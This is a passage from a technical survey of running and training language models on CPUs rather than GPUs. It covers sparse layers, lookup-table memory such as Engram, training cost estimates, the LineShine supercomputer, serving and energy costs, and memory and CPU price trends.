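That estimate seems to cover only the scoring and mixing, not the four attention matrices. In BERT-base, those matrices have 2.4 million weights per layer, the same number as 1,536 feed-forward neurons. With them included, the feed-forward layers do about 65% of BERT-base's arithmetic. Even if the feed-forward layers took no time, the whole model would be at most 2.8 times as fast.

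The speedup was 78 times rather than 341 because Intel's fastest matrix routines work only on dense blocks, so the tree had to use slower ones. It was 255 times as fast as dense code built from the same slower routines.

The 2023 paper reported that a tree on an Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU was 3.15 times as fast as the best dense code. But in comments on the Hugging Face page for *Exponentially Faster Language Modelling*, Belcak told users that all the versions except the CPU ones would be slower than ordinary dense layers. *UltraSparseBERT* (2024), the conference version of the work, then reported a new GPU program 4.1 times as fast as the best dense code. Belcak and Wattenhofer noted there that neither of their two new GPU programs would have been possible in October 2023, because the software tools were not ready.

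The tree therefore speeds up the CPU by a factor of 78 and the GPU by only 4.1. By peak ratings, the A6000 does dense arithmetic about a hundred times as fast as that laptop chip, so on this one layer the laptop running the tree would roughly match the GPU running dense code. If the GPU also ran the tree, it would still be several times faster.

Belcak wrote in the same comments that the group lacked the resources to train a large generative model with trees, and the 2024 paper still covers only BERT-sized models. Training trees to imitate the dense layers of an already trained model would take fewer resources. Belcak had tried this with BERT, and the best result was off by about 20% for each output number. Fine-tuning might reduce the error, but Belcak suspected that a tree can't fully imitate a dense layer of the same size.

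### Searching a table with half-keys

A layer can also store a large table of vectors and read only a few rows for each token. The difficulty is finding the right rows. The simplest design gives each row a key and compares the token's query with every key, which takes as long as a dense layer would.

Product-key memory, which researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced in 2019, reduces the computation needed for the search by building each key from two halves. A table with 1,048,576 rows needs only 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves, because every pair of halves is the key of one row. The model splits its query in two and scores each half against the 1,024 half-keys on its side. A row's score is the sum of its two half-scores. To find the best 32 rows, the model takes the best 32 half-keys on each side and compares the 1,024 sums they form. The best 32 rows are among these, because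 replacing a half-key outside the top 32 with any of those 32 gives a better row.

The search takes as much computation as comparing the query with 1,024 full keys instead of a million. Search time grows with the square root of the number of rows, so a table four times as large takes twice as long to search.

Google DeepMind's PEER (2024) uses the same search to choose from more than a million single-neuron experts. Meta's memory layers, from the same year, scaled the tables up to 128 billion parameters, and the largest improvement was in factual answers.

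These tables are awkward to keep in CPU memory while a GPU runs the rest of the model. The query comes from the layer just before the search, so the needed rows aren't known in advance, and the GPU must wait for them to cross the PCIe link.

### Engram: looking up phrases

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduce Engram, a module from DeepSeek and Peking University that avoids this wait by using the text itself to choose rows. They argue that a transformer spends several early layers recognizing that a run of tokens forms one familiar name, when it could look the name up instead.

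At each token, Engram uses a fixed hash function to turn the last two tokens, and the last three, into row numbers in a table of learned vectors. It doesn't search the table, so a bigger table requires no more arithmetic. Before hashing, Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.

Different phrases sometimes share a row because there are far more phrases than rows. Engram therefore looks up each phrase in several tables, each with its own hash function, and joins the resulting rows. Two phrases that share a row in one table will probably not share one in the others.

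The rows may still be wrong for the context, for example when a phrase has two meanings. A gate deals with this. If h is the token's current list of d numbers and e the vector from the table, the gate is

$$\alpha=\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)\cdot\text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where W_K is a learned matrix, norm rescales a list to a standard size, and the sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model multiplies the retrieved information by α. If the vector doesn't fit the context, α falls towards zero and the lookup has little effect.

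To test whether this is a good use of parameters, Cheng and colleagues trained models with the same total and active parameters but moved some parameters from experts to Engram tables. In models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, the best results came from giving Engram 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters. In the larger model, this lowered the prediction loss from 1.725 to 1.711. The loss rose again when the tables took so many parameters that too few experts were left.

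A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram beat an MoE model of the same size and compute by 3.4 points on MMLU, a knowledge test, and by 5.0 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues think the reasoning improved because the early layers no longer had to reconstruct familiar phrases.

### Keeping the table in CPU memory

A program can compute Engram's row numbers as soon as it has the tokens, before the GPU starts the first layer. The CPU can then fetch the rows from main memory and send them over PCIe while the GPU computes the layers before the module. Placing the module later in the model would leave more time for the transfer, but the models did better with it in the early layers. Cheng and colleagues found that keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in main memory slowed the model by less than 3%.

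DeepSeek has since used Engram in a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an MoE model with 552 billion ordinary parameters and 196 billion more in Engram tables. The two tables are attached to layers 1 and 14 of 40, and each has 384 million rows of 256 numbers, according to *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026). At 8 bits per number, they take up about 197 GB. That much HBM would cost about $5,900 at Wang and colleagues' rough prices, compared with $590 for ordinary server memory.

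Each token requires reading very few bytes by comparison. Reading 16 rows from each table would take 8 KB per token, or about 260 MB for a 32,000-token prompt, which PCIe 4.0 can carry in under 10 milliseconds. Each row fills four cache lines, so the processor uses nearly everything it reads even though the rows are scattered. The program knows all the addresses in advance, so it can also request many rows at once instead of waiting for them one by one.

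Engram therefore differs from expert routing, where a larger batch needs more of the model and soon uses up the CPU's bandwidth. Under the same assumption, a server processing 10,000 tokens per second would read only 82 MB/s of rows. Because it reads so little, Engram also gives the CPU little to compute. The accelerators do the rest of the model's arithmetic, and main memory serves as cheap storage.

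A server without a GPU also benefits, because looking up knowledge in the tables uses almost no bandwidth. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion active parameters per token in decode, or 8 GB at INT4, so the server with 440 GB/s could reach at most 55 tokens per second, compared with 8.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek reports that the base model performs about as well as its earlier V4-Pro with a quarter of the active parameters. Engram may account for only part of the improvement, because DeepSeek also made other changes, including a new attention design and better training data.

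Other groups are trying to make the tables even cheaper to store. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes connecting several servers to a shared pool of memory through a link called CXL, so that each server doesn't need its own copy of the tables. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) cites work on storing the rows at two-bit precision and on keeping them on solid-state drives.

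Scattered reads are more wasteful on a drive, which usually delivers at least 4 KB at a time, 16 times the size of a 256-byte row. With 32 rows per token, the drive would read about 130 KB, still far less than the 12.7 GB of experts that colibrì may have to read for each token of GLM-5.3. Cheng and colleagues suggest keeping common phrases in fast memory and only the rare ones on the drive, because a small share of phrases accounts for most lookups.

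GPUs handle the lookups less well when there are few tokens. *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* reports a test that moved parts of Engram from an AMD GPU to two FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire for a particular task. The module ran 5.2 times as fast with 8 tokens and 5.9 times as fast with 32, but only 1.15 times as fast with 1,024. The test used DeepSeek's demonstration code, which computes the hashes on the CPU, and timed only the Engram module.

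## Training without accelerators

Apart from SLIDE, which trained wide recommendation networks on CPUs, the systems described so far run models that are already trained. Training repeats three steps many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. The backward pass then calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and the optimizer adjusts the weights. Training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two of them in the forward pass. The backward pass takes the other four because it computes two gradients (directions in which to adjust) for every matrix, one for the matrix's own weights and one for the layer below.

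Training batches are large enough to remove the advantage that makes MoE models attractive on CPUs. If a step uses a million tokens, each of DeepSeek-V3's 256 routed experts processes about 31,000 of them, and by the overlap formula no expert goes unused. Training speed is then limited by arithmetic, where accelerators have their biggest lead. Small batches don't solve this, because thousands of processors need enough tokens to share at each step. MoE routing still cuts the arithmetic 18-fold compared with a dense model of the same size, but it does so on GPUs too.

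Training also needs far more memory than inference. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 340 GB at INT4. A common training setup stores each weight, its gradient and two running averages for the optimizer. At 32 bits each, that comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or 10.7 TB. Storing the forward pass's intermediate values for the backward pass adds to this total, and lower precision reduces it. Memory capacity alone doesn't rule out CPUs, since 10.7 TB of ordinary server memory costs about $32,000 at Wang and colleagues' rough prices.

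The machines must also exchange results. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates this traffic for DeepSeek-V3, whose experts were spread over many GPUs. Each token's 7,168 numbers must reach eight experts in each of 58 layers. At 16 bits per number, that is 6.7 MB per token, or about 10²⁰ bytes for the whole run, which 2,048 GPUs would need more than 11 days to receive over the network at 50 GB/s each. Sending the experts' results back and running the backward pass multiply that several times, so the traffic alone could have taken longer than the actual 55-day run. DeepSeek sent data while the GPUs were computing and moved much of the traffic to NVLink, Nvidia's faster link between neighbouring GPUs. Ordinary CPU servers have no NVLink, although slower processors would also generate the traffic more slowly.

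### DeepSeek-V3 in socket-years

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800 GPUs, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is 304 GPU-years, which 2,048 GPUs completed in about 54 days. Epoch AI estimates the arithmetic from the 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx 3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

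The best expert routine in KTransformers reached 21.3 trillion operations per second on one Xeon socket (one processor). At that rate, the training would take

$$\frac{3.3\times10^{24}}{21.3\times10^{12}}\approx1.5\times10^{11}\ \text{seconds}\approx4{,}900\ \text{socket-years}$$

It takes 16 CPU sockets to replace one GPU, and about 33,000 to finish training in the same 54 days. DeepSeek priced its GPUs at $2 per hour, so a socket would have to rent for about 12 cents per hour to match the cost.

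The true figure would be worse. The GPU-hours include everything that slowed the real run, such as waiting for the network. Each H800 averaged about 343 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI puts that at around 23% of the chip's peak, within the 15–35% it normally assumes for pre-training. The CPU figure covers only the expert layers in a forward pass and leaves out attention, the backward pass, the optimizer and all communication. DeepSeek also trained largely with 8-bit floating-point numbers, and these Xeons have no native instructions for them.

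Newer CPUs would narrow the gap. Intel's Xeon 6 has a 16-bit peak of about 390 trillion operations per second, five times that of the older Xeon. If software reached the same 29% of peak, about three sockets would match an H800. This estimate is extrapolated from a specification, and the H800 is no longer a current GPU.

### A supercomputer without GPUs

The best evidence that CPUs can train at scale comes from LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that ranked first among supercomputers in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*. It has 40,960 LX2 processors with 304 Arm cores each. *Report on the Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) notes that the chip's manufacturer is not stated. The LX2 differs a great deal from an ordinary server CPU because it has SME matrix units and 32 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 4 TB/s. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine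 Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* describes the matrix units as AI acceleration embedded in the processor.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, used LineShine to train an MoE model that predicts the forces between atoms. The largest version has 11.5 billion parameters, of which 2.9 billion are active. It trained at up to 1.2 quintillion (10¹⁸) operations per second, or 24% of the machine's theoretical peak. On another Chinese supercomputer, with about 45,000 GPU-type accelerators, the same model reached 1.05 quintillion. Per chip, LineShine's CPUs were about a quarter faster than those accelerators.

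That result probably wouldn't carry over to language models. Zhou and colleagues needed 32-bit arithmetic to keep the simulated forces accurate, but developers train language models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The accelerators are rated seven times as fast at 16 bits as at 32. On a standard test that allows low precision, LineShine came only fourth, which TOP500 links to its lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. Zhou and colleagues also measured the larger models' speed in runs of only 1,000 steps. They fully trained only a version with 1.1 billion parameters, and they don't clearly say which machine they used.

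Getting this speed took a lot of software work. PyTorch can't overlap communication with arithmetic on a CPU the way it does on a GPU, so in each group of 38 cores, Zhou and colleagues reserved five for communication and one for the operating system. They also used a separate copying engine to move data from ordinary memory to HBM before it was needed. On an eighth of the machine, these and other changes cut the time per step for the largest model from 40.7 to 8.1 seconds.

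If LineShine trained a language model at 1.2 quintillion operations per second, it would need about 32 days to do the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3. That would make it about 1.7 times as fast as DeepSeek's 2,048-GPU cluster. LineShine draws 42 MW, while a cluster of that size would draw roughly 3 MW at 1.3 kW per GPU, including the rest of each server. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* compares another LineShine training run with xAI's Colossus cluster. At similar utilisation, Colossus would deliver about 75 quintillion operations per second, nearly fifty times as many as LineShine did in that run.

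The table puts these rates side by side.

| Processor | Trillion operations per second | Source of the rate | Chip-years for DeepSeek-V3 | Chips to finish in 54 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 GPU | 343 | DeepSeek's actual run | 304 | 2,048 |
| Xeon Platinum 8452Y | 21.3 | Expert routine alone | 4,900 | 33,000 |
| LX2 | 29 | 32-bit training of the atomic model | 3,600 | 24,000 |
| Xeon 6 | 113 | Assumed 29% of 16-bit peak | 920 | 6,200 |

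### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

CPUs are already useful for fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model using a small amount of new data. A popular method, LoRA, freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added beside some of them, so the optimizer stores data only for those matrices. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes using LoRA on DeepSeek-V3 with attention on two RTX 4090 cards and the experts on a Xeon. The fine-tuning took 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.2–1.3 TB of main memory. The cloud company HPC-AI put the minimum for fine-tuning the same model without moving work to the CPU at 24 H100s.

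Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on a set of African medical questions raised its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 58% to 79%. The developers used at most 20,000 examples in most tests, and they present the tests as evidence that the system works, not as general findings about training.

The system processed about 40 tokens per second, so a million tokens would take seven hours, and DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take 11,600 years. Each H800 in DeepSeek's run processed about 1,540 tokens per second, 38 times as many, while also updating all the weights. By this measure, the estimate of 16 sockets per GPU is optimistic.

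The CPU ran the expert arithmetic at about 18 trillion operations per second in both passes, close to the rate in the worked example. At that rate, by KVCache-AI's count of operations, the arithmetic should take about 50 of the 203 seconds in each training step. Attention, moving data and other work take up the rest.

Chen and colleagues added fine-tuning for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters, two days after the DeepSeek version. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers v0.6.1* reports that a later rewrite halved the CPU memory needed and made training 6 to 12 times as fast as with ZeRO-Offload, an older way of keeping training data in CPU memory.

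Reinforcement learning would also be slow on CPUs, even though much of it consists of generating text rather than updating the model. The model writes many answers to each question, and training reinforces the better ones. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens in its main reinforcement learning phase, though the number could be half that. The hybrid server that LMSYS tested with many simultaneous requests produced 88 tokens per second, even with eight GPUs helping, so it would need over 700 years to generate 2 trillion tokens. At the 1,850 tokens per second that each GPU averages in DeepSeek's deployment, the same work would take about 35 GPU-years.

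### Skipping zeros during training

A method that removes arithmetic as well as memory reads keeps its benefit in large batches. *SparseTrain*, by Gong, Ji and colleagues, uses the zeros that the rectifier produces while a CPU trains image networks. These zeros change with every image and weight update, so the program can't pack the non-zero values in advance the way it can for a pruned network.

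SparseTrain keeps the data in a dense layout and checks for zeros during computation. One instruction compares 16 input values with zero, and the program then loops over only the non-zero ones. The check takes little time compared with the work it can save, because a convolutional layer multiplies each input value by many weights. Using one loop instead of 16 separate branches also reduces branch mispredictions.

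Gong and colleagues estimate that this made training 2.19 times as fast for VGG16, an older image classifier, and 1.31 times as fast for ResNet-50. These figures exclude the first convolutional layer and are relative to Intel's dense code on the same processor, not to a GPU. ResNet-50 gains less partly because it rescales values before the rectifier, which removes nearly all the zeros from part of the backward pass. A version without the rescaling trained 1.51 times as fast as its dense baseline.

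SparseTrain relies on AVX-512, so the case for it is weaker on newer Xeons, which also have AMX. AMX has eight times the peak speed of AVX-512, so in theory skipping zeros with AVX-512 beats dense AMX code only if more than seven-eighths of the values are zero. Gong and colleagues cite 40% to 90% zeros as typical for the rectifier.

### Sparse from the start

Pruning normally begins with a trained dense network, so it can't reduce the compute needed for that first training run. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a randomly initialised dense network contains small subnetworks that, trained alone, reach similar accuracy in a similar number of steps. Training only such a subnetwork could avoid the dense run, but the standard way to find one is to train the full network first and see which weights end up large.

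Another approach keeps the network sparse throughout training, dropping weak connections and adding new ones. One well-known method decides where to add them by occasionally computing gradients for all the missing connections, which briefly requires dense arithmetic. The method also usually needs longer training to match a dense network's accuracy.

OpenAI researchers trained small transformers in 2025 with nearly all weights set to zero, because fewer connections make a model easier to interpret. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They estimated that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Efficiency wasn't their aim, so a method designed for speed might do much better. But for one older Xeon socket to match an H800, that method would have to cut arithmetic about 16-fold without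 slowing the remaining operations.

MoE is the form of sparse-from-scratch training that developers use at scale. Routing applies from the first step, so they don't have to train a dense version first, but MoE suits accelerators too.

### The hardware behind current MoE models

Developers who have disclosed their hardware trained their large MoE language models on accelerators. DeepSeek used Nvidia GPUs. Intel, which sells CPUs with matrix units, also used GPUs for its own experiments. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora Super Computer* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, on 4 trillion tokens using 3,072 of Aurora's GPU tiles (sections of a GPU). The team also trained a 220-billion-parameter model on its first 100 billion tokens and ran it on up to 12,288 tiles, with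 about 90% scaling efficiency.

No developer appears to have pre-trained a language model of that size on CPUs alone. ThirdAI, the company that grew out of SLIDE, announced a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on CPUs, but it was a recommendation model. TechSpot reports that ACE, a set of matrix instructions that Intel and AMD are planning, is meant for smaller models and quick responses, not for replacing GPUs in large-scale training.

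## The cost of serving many users

Serving a model to thousands of people is mainly a question of cost. If a machine rents for p dollars per hour and generates s tokens per second for all its users together, a million tokens cost

$$\frac{10^{6}\,p}{3{,}600\,s}\ \text{dollars}$$

A slow CPU can still serve users at a lower cost than a GPU if its hourly price is low enough. Large batches make this less likely because they let the GPU use arithmetic units that sit idle when it serves one user.

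### Where CPUs were cheaper

The most useful measured comparison of CPUs and GPUs comes from security research. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 7B, a dense model, in secure modes that hide a program's data from the cloud company that owns the machine. The CPU was a 60-core Intel Xeon Platinum 8580 with AMX, which costs $10,710, and the GPU was an Nvidia H100 with 94 GB of memory, which costs about $30,000. The researchers calculated costs from Google Cloud's spot prices, the discounted rates for spare machines.

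With 128-token prompts and answers, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU when each handled one request at a time. The gap shrank as the batch grew and closed at 128 requests. Prompt length had a larger effect. With four requests at a time, doubling the input changed the GPU from 86% more expensive than the CPU to 10% cheaper. Chrapek and colleagues explain that the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt length, but only in proportion to the batch size.

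Renting more CPU cores lowered the cost per token, but only up to about 32 cores. Beyond that, the cores were waiting for memory. The previous Xeon generation rents for almost half as much and is at most 40% slower, so it could cut the cost per token by about another sixth.

The secure modes slowed both chips by similar amounts, mostly under 10%, so they don't explain the CPU's advantage. But they limit the choice of GPU. Nvidia offers its secure mode only on whole H100s and the newer B100, while customers who don't need it can rent an older GPU or a slice of an H100. Llama 2 7B uses about 14 GB at 16 bits, so renting the whole card means paying for a lot of unused memory. The CPU's advantage would probably shrink without the security requirement. Intel supplied hardware and funding for the study. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for an MoE model.

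### How large services keep every expert busy

Large services spread their experts over many linked GPUs so that each expert has many tokens to process at once. DeepSeek puts two routed experts from every layer on each GPU, so it needs 128 GPUs to hold all 256 routed experts in each layer. At each layer, a GPU computes attention for its own users' tokens and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its eight experts. Each expert processes the tokens it receives as one batch and sends the results back.

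DeepSeek averages 1,850 tokens per second for each GPU and 20 for each user, so a GPU serves about 92 users and the group of 128 serves about 11,800. At each step, the group processes one token per user, and each token uses 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert processes about 370 tokens. With 8-bit weights, the GPU does about 740 operations for each byte of expert weights it reads, compared with 2 for a single user. An H100 can do roughly 600 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so memory no longer limits the speed of its expert layers. Wang and colleagues likewise write that cloud services with tens of thousands of simultaneous requests benefit because so many of the requests use the same experts.

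The arrangement depends on a fast network. At this speed, sending tokens to their experts uses up to about 12 GB/s of bandwidth per GPU, and returning the results uses the same amount.

At large batch sizes, mixture-of-experts (MoE) routing saves money by reducing arithmetic rather than memory reads, so a provider can benefit from sparsity without switching to CPUs.

*Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates GPU serving costs from a mathematical model rather than measurements. Its most efficient setup for Mixtral 8x22B at 16 bits uses 23 H100s to serve 197 requests at once, each at 128 tokens per second, for $0.54 per million tokens. This implies a rental price of about $2 per GPU-hour. The dense Llama 3 70B costs $0.27 at 8 bits, but the lower precision accounts for some of the difference.

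### A worked example

*Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon's price for a server with eight H100s as $55.04 per hour, or $6.88 per GPU. It lists CPU capacity at $0.03 to $0.06 per hour for each virtual CPU (vCPU), which is usually one of a core's two threads.

Wang and colleagues' hybrid server has two 32-core processors, or 128 vCPUs, so its CPUs would cost $3.84 to $7.68 per hour. The table leaves out the cost of the server's consumer GPUs, which favours the server. The table also includes AMD's test of Mixtral-8x7B on a 128-core processor, as an example of a CPU running a large batch.

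| Hardware | Model | Requests at once | Tokens/s in total | Dollars per hour | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid server, two EPYC 9355 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 21.5 | 3.84–7.68 | 50–99 |
| Hybrid server, two EPYC 9355 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 33.6 | 3.84–7.68 | 32–63 |
| One 128-core EPYC | Mixtral-8x7B | 128 | 220 | 7.68–15.36 | 10–19 |
| One GPU in DeepSeek's cluster | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Thousands across the cluster | 1,850 | 6.88 | 1.03 |

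Even with two users, the hybrid server would have to rent for about 12 cents per hour to match the GPU's cost per token. The GPU's cost would fall to $0.30 per million tokens at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to price its training run. The table covers only decode, and including prompts would probably widen the gap because prefill speed depends on arithmetic speed.

The comparison changes for someone who needs a private copy of the model and uses it for a few minutes a day, because they pay mostly for idle hours. The hybrid server's CPUs cost $4 to $8 per hour, while the eight-GPU server costs $55.

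CPU servers could in principle spread the experts out as GPU clusters do, but nobody appears to have tested this at scale. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token, so a Xeon Platinum 8452Y running at the 21.3 trillion operations per second that KTransformers reached could generate at most 288 tokens per second. At that speed and Amazon's rates for the chip's 72 threads, a million tokens would cost $2 to $4, two to four times as much as on the GPU.

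However, this estimate allows no time for network communication or for reading the attention cache. Each processor would also need to read the 17 billion parameters that every token uses, plus its two experts from each layer. Reading them at INT4 takes about 50 milliseconds per step, which is all the time available at 20 tokens per second. Newer CPUs with several times the memory bandwidth would have more time to spare.

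### Energy per token

Published energy measurements of MoE models are mostly from GPUs. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) measured ten models on a server with four H100s. Mixtral-8x7B used about as much energy per token as a dense model with 8 billion parameters, and a third to a half as much as dense models of similar accuracy. The Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters used only 7.3 times as much energy per token as the one with 1 billion, which suggests that small models use a large GPU inefficiently.

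Batch size matters more for MoE models than for dense ones. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that, on H100 and H200 GPUs, MoE models use more fixed energy than dense models when there are few simultaneous requests. Larger batches spread that energy over more tokens and narrow the gap.

Energy per token also depends on the length of the answer. In one test with a dense 1-billion-parameter model, it fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules when the answers grew from 10 to 512 tokens, because the energy used to process the prompt stayed the same.

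Wang and colleagues write that CPU-based systems are more power-efficient with few users, but they don't report measurements. No study appears to have measured energy per token for the same MoE model on a CPU and a GPU.

Rated power gives a rough estimate of the energy used per token. Intel's server with two Xeon 6980P processors generated 14.7 tokens per second running DeepSeek-R1. The processors are rated at 500 W each, so they would use about 68 joules per token, not counting memory. A GPU in DeepSeek's cluster, at 1.3 kW including its share of the server, would use about 0.7 joules per token, roughly a hundredth as much.

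With a single user, the CPU and GPU servers could be much closer in energy use per token. A server with eight H100s would draw about 10.4 kW at full load, so it would have to generate about 150 tokens per second for that user to match the CPU. The GPUs would probably draw less than full power while waiting for memory, so they might match the CPU at a lower speed.

### Sharing large batches between a CPU and a GPU

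Some large-batch work, such as processing a collection of documents overnight, needs high total output but not quick answers. Son and colleagues designed CoX-MoE for this kind of work on a machine with one GPU. They argue that Mixtral-8x22B needs about 350 GB of memory at 16-bit precision to process 64 requests of 4,096 tokens, which would take roughly five H100s costing up to $200,000 in total.

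Earlier programs keep most of the experts in main memory and split a large batch into smaller pieces, because the intermediate results of the full batch don't fit on the GPU. In MoE models, each piece sends only a few tokens to each expert, so the GPU spends most of its time rereading the same weights for every piece. When Son and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B this way, experts took up over 97.5% of the time, and halving the piece size nearly doubled the time spent on experts.

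CoX-MoE still processes attention in small pieces when memory is short, but it recombines them before the expert layers so that each expert processes all its tokens at once. The CPU runs some experts with AMX while the GPU runs others. CoX-MoE can also move attention to the CPU, which frees GPU memory for experts. With attention on the GPU, intermediate data took up 84.6% of GPU memory and experts 11.5%. Moving attention to the CPU raised the experts' share to 58.5% and cut the total time by 40%, even though attention became slower. CoX-MoE also tests a sample of the requests in advance and keeps the experts used most on the GPU.

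Son and colleagues tested three MoE models on a Xeon Platinum 8452Y paired with an A100, an H100 or an RTX 6000 Ada. With 1,024 requests at once, CoX-MoE was 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast as MoE-Lightning, the best earlier program. In a separate test with 512 requests on the RTX 6000 Ada, each improvement added some speed:

| Version | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|
| MoE-Lightning | 16.8 |
| Recombined batches, with experts on both processors | 25.5 |
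| Attention moved to the CPU | 32.3 |
| Popular experts kept on the GPU | 34.1 |

At 34.1 tokens per second in total, each of the 512 requests gets one new token about every 15 seconds. The paper compares CoX-MoE only with other programs that keep weights in main memory and gives no cost or energy figures. An ordinary GPU server with a higher purchase price could still be much cheaper per token.

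The paper may also make the CPU look more capable than it is. Son and colleagues give peak speeds of 144 trillion operations per second for AMX on one processor and 364 trillion for the RTX 6000 Ada, suggesting that the CPU is 40% as fast as the GPU. *DualPace* (2026) cites a measured AMX speed of only 20 trillion on the same Xeon generation, close to what KTransformers reached. In its own tests of matrix operations from Llama 3.1 8B, a 12-core Xeon was about ten times slower than an RTX 4090 with AMX and up to nearly 100 times slower without it.

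*DualPace* also cites 40 trillion operations per second for the newer Xeon 6 generation, about a third of the 113 trillion assumed in the earlier training estimate. If this measured figure is typical, matching one H800 would take about nine Xeon 6 processors instead of three.

### Server memory is no longer cheap

Wang and colleagues' prices of $3 per gigabyte for ordinary server memory (DDR5) and $30 for HBM were reasonable in 2025 but are now out of date. Memory makers quote prices per gigabit, so the table converts recent figures from TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* and The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) to prices per gigabyte (eight gigabits).

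| Memory | Reported price | Dollars per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 chip of 16 gigabits, October 2025 | $8.70 per chip | 4 |
| DDR5 chip of 16 gigabits, September 2026 | $48 per chip | 24 |
| Average across DRAM types, third quarter of 2026 | $1.90 per gigabit | 15 |
| Samsung's HBM3E, 2026 | About $1.50 per gigabit | 12 |
| HBM4, rising towards | $4 per gigabit | 32 |

By these figures, DDR5 now costs more than the HBM3E on many current accelerators, and HBM4 costs only about a third more than DDR5. HBM prices have risen more slowly because makers mostly sell it under long-term contracts. The Tribune reports that Samsung is asking for more than $4 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, so the gap between HBM4 and DDR5 may widen again.

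At $24 per gigabyte, enough memory for Kimi K3's 1.4 TB of weights would cost about $34,000, compared with $4,200 at the older price. The price of the memory itself is therefore no longer much of a reason to use CPUs. Kimi K3 would still be much cheaper to hold on a CPU server, though, because customers can't buy HBM separately from accelerators. Holding 1.4 TB would take 15 H100s with 94 GB each, which would cost $450,000 at the $30,000 per GPU that Chrapek and colleagues give.

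The shortage will probably continue. Revenue from DRAM, the type of memory that includes DDR5 and HBM, rose 369% in a year while shipments rose about 4%, according to TechRadar. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that price rises have slowed, but that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce, in its *Server DRAM Industry Analysis* (2026), expects supply to remain tight in future years because memory production is growing more slowly than server CPU production.

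### AI agents and the shortage of server CPUs

Server CPUs are also in short supply. Intel and AMD have signed longer purchase agreements with Chinese server customers, according to AsiaOne's *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (2026). James reports in *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (2026) that prices have jumped by more than 40% and that the deals guarantee volumes for about a year but don't fix prices. Intel is converting some of its laptop chip capacity to server chips, and says shortages of wafers and chip substrates are limiting its output (Business Today, *Intel is diverting chip making capacity to meet AI demand*, 2026).

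AI agents are a major cause of the demand for CPUs, but mostly to support GPUs and run tools. Chung and colleagues explain that an agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step. The GPU can reuse its cache for over 95% of the text, but the CPU has to split all of it into tokens again. With long conversations and large batches, tokenization took up to about 80% of the wait for the first token. Giving an overloaded server more CPU cores cut the wait by a factor of 1.5 to 7. At Amazon's rates, adding 16 vCPUs raises the price of an eight-H100 server by only about 1.5%.

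TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that servers are moving from about one CPU for every four GPUs towards one CPU per GPU. The CPUs in GPU servers may therefore have less time to run experts, as CoX-MoE requires. Anyone running models on CPUs alone must also compete with GPU operators for the same processors and memory.

### The claim that CPUs have 12–15% of the market

*Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* says that CPU-based inference of language models has a 12–15% share of an AI chip market worth $300–400 billion, citing an article from the market research firm IDTechEx. That article, *AI Chips for Data Center and Cloud to Exceed $400 Billion* (2025), forecasts $453 billion in sales of all data-centre AI chips by 2030, growing 14% a year from 2025, which implies about $235 billion in 2025. Its text gives no share for CPU inference. The 12–15% figure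 might come from the article's chart of the market by chip type, but sales of AI-capable CPUs don't show how much inference runs on them.

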